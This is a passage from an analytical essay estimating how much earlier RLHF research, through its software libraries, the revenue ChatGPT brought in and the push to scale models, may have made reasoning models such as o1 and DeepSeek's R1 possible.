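Hardly anyone seems to have examined this question for reasoning models since 2024, and nobody appears to have estimated how long any delay would have been. Lambert comes closest to arguing that RLHF made reasoning training possible. He recalls Yann LeCun's 2016 comparison of intelligence to a cake, in which reinforcement learning was only the cherry on top. Lambert sees RLHF as the precursor that began to fill that role in language models, and reasoning training as the confirmation. He also lists ChatGPT's RLHF among the successes that answered years of claims that reinforcement learning "doesn't work yet". He describes the order of these developments but doesn't estimate how much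 longer reasoning training would have taken without RLHF.

*AGI with RL is Bad News for Safety*, written about three months after o1's announcement, objects to reinforcement learning that makes models more capable, but accepts RLHF and similar methods as long as they don't dramatically raise capabilities. So even a critic worried about acceleration could treat RLHF as different. But this distinction is based on the purpose of each kind of training, so it is little evidence of whether skills and tools passed from one to the other.

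RLHF could have led to reasoning models sooner, either technically, by providing code, algorithms and trained people, or economically, by bringing in revenue, attention and computing power.

### The dates

Thirty months passed between InstructGPT in March 2022 and o1-preview in September 2024. Such a long delay suggests that reasoning models needed more than RLHF tools, most likely strong enough base models or the knowledge of how to use them. The actual delay was somewhat shorter, because OpenAI had the method behind o1 working internally well before the release.

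Copying was far quicker. DeepSeek published R1 130 days after o1-preview, and must have had a working version earlier, since it used one to prepare data for V3 in December. TinyZero appeared within days of R1. Lambert lists 13 more notable reasoning-model reports between the end of March and the middle of June 2025, from companies including ByteDance, Microsoft, Xiaomi and Mistral. Raschka reports in *The State of Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning* that xAI and Anthropic had also added "thinking" buttons to their chatbots by that spring. He suggests that the response to GPT-4.5 and Llama 4 was muted partly because they lacked training for reasoning.

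The RLHF libraries largely explain this speed for the small open projects, because a team with a finished training loop needs only to write a reward function. But a team without one could also catch up quickly if the loop was simple to write, so the dates alone don't show that the libraries were necessary. Teams copying the method in 2025 also had R1's published recipe, its outputs to imitate and strong base models to download.

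They also knew that it could be done. In an interview summarized in TeamDay's *John Schulman*, Schulman said that with full hindsight a few people could have reached the level of GPT-3.5 in 2018 or 2019. TeamDay concludes that people were held back by a lack of knowledge and conviction. But Schulman also calls OpenAI's Universe project, which collected games and web tasks for training agents, a deeply correct idea that came a decade too early. Knowing what to build would not have been enough there, because the models were not ready.

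OpenAI's experience is the best guide to how much the tools mattered. It could run PPO on very large models by 2022 and had been working on reasoning since 2021, but it didn't release o1 until 2024. DeepSeek, using its own software, followed 130 days later with R1. Both companies had tools, so tools can't explain the difference in speed. DeepSeek also had a head start, since it had been using GRPO on mathematics since at least February 2024, before o1 came out.

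### An estimate of the delay from missing software

Without the RLHF libraries, engineers might have needed roughly six months to build equivalent software. This estimate assumes they still had the pretraining and serving software those libraries build on, such as Megatron and vLLM. HybridFlow added about 12,000 lines of code to tools of this kind. Five experienced engineers, each finishing 30 tested lines a day, would need 80 working days to write that much, or about four months, plus two months to get large runs stable. At 60 lines a day the total would be four months, and at 15 lines it would be ten.

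Whether this delays a reasoning model depends on when the work starts. If $L$ is the time needed to write the software and $s$ is the time until everything else is ready, including the base model, then

$$\text{delay} = \max(0,\; L - s)$$

| Situation | $s$ | $L$ = 4 months | $L$ = 6 months | $L$ = 10 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open project that starts when R1 appears | 0 | 4 | 6 | 10 |
| Laboratory that starts 6 months before its base model is ready | 6 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
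| Laboratory that starts a year before | 12 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Under the middle assumption, the first open reproductions would have come out in about July 2025 instead of January. The first reasoning models might not have been delayed, because OpenAI had about three years between starting on reasoning and releasing o1, and could have written the software while it waited for better base models.

The weakest assumption is that the engineers know what to build. A team new to reinforcement learning on language models could lose months to a run that fails for reasons nobody has yet described, and the calculation includes only two months for such trouble. But some RLHF habits, such as initializing the critic from a reward model, hurt training on long answers, so a team starting fresh would also have avoided a few mistakes.

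### Revenue, attention and computing power

ChatGPT had an estimated 100 million monthly users two months after launch. If RLHF made that popularity possible, and the resulting money paid for researchers and processors, then RLHF hastened reasoning models even if they reused none of its code.

OpenAI released o1-preview about 21 months after ChatGPT. Starting from Habryka and Christiano's figures, suppose that ChatGPT raised investment by 2% to 5% throughout that period and that progress is proportional to investment. Without ChatGPT, the same progress would have taken between two weeks and a month longer. Habryka and Christiano were writing before most of the money arrived, so their percentage may be far too low. If the increase was 20%, the delay would be a little over four months. RLHF would account for about half of the delay on Habryka's view, and much less on Christiano's.

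All these delays are probably overestimates, because they assume that progress is proportional to spending. Doubling a research budget seldom doubles the speed of research, and new money takes time to turn into data centres. A company might also have protected its reasoning project and cut something else.

R1's cost suggests that reasoning training did not need an investment boom. At the GPU rental price DeepSeek assumed, the computing for V3 and R1 together cost about $5.9 million. That figure leaves out salaries and earlier experiments, but many companies could have afforded it without ChatGPT. DeepSeek's money came from a Chinese hedge fund, not from chatbot revenue. But the fund set up DeepSeek in 2023, a few months after ChatGPT drew the world's attention to language models, and ChatGPT may have influenced that decision.

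OpenAI's reasoning project is harder to credit to the boom, because it began in 2021, before ChatGPT. Extra money could have made it larger and faster, but any estimate of how much would be a guess.

### Larger models for the sake of human feedback

Human-feedback research may also have hastened reasoning models by giving researchers a reason to build larger base models. In a filmed conversation among the founders of Anthropic, Dario Amodei, who had led the safety team at OpenAI, says that RLHF was "the whole reason for scaling these models up" because the existing models were not smart enough for it. Christiano also describes this difficulty in his history of the project. In 2017 he and Alec Radford tried a prototype on an older type of language model, and the results did not look promising enough to continue. Amodei's claim is not just hindsight, since he told an interviewer in 2019 that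 he wanted a language model strong enough for people to discuss human values with it.

If he is right, the wish to do RLHF helped produce GPT-2 and GPT-3, and so brought forward the base models that reasoning training needed. This effect could be larger than anything the libraries saved. But "the whole reason" is surely too strong. Another founder says in the same conversation that the scaling work was also meant to forecast AI trends, so that people would take safety seriously. Radford had developed the first GPT without any connection to safety research, and Google had invented the transformer, the network design it used. Once larger models worked, other companies had good commercial reasons to build them.

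Christiano took a similar view of his own field, AI safety. He thought the strongest argument that safety researchers had accelerated AI rested on their part in training language models, and that RLHF itself mattered less.
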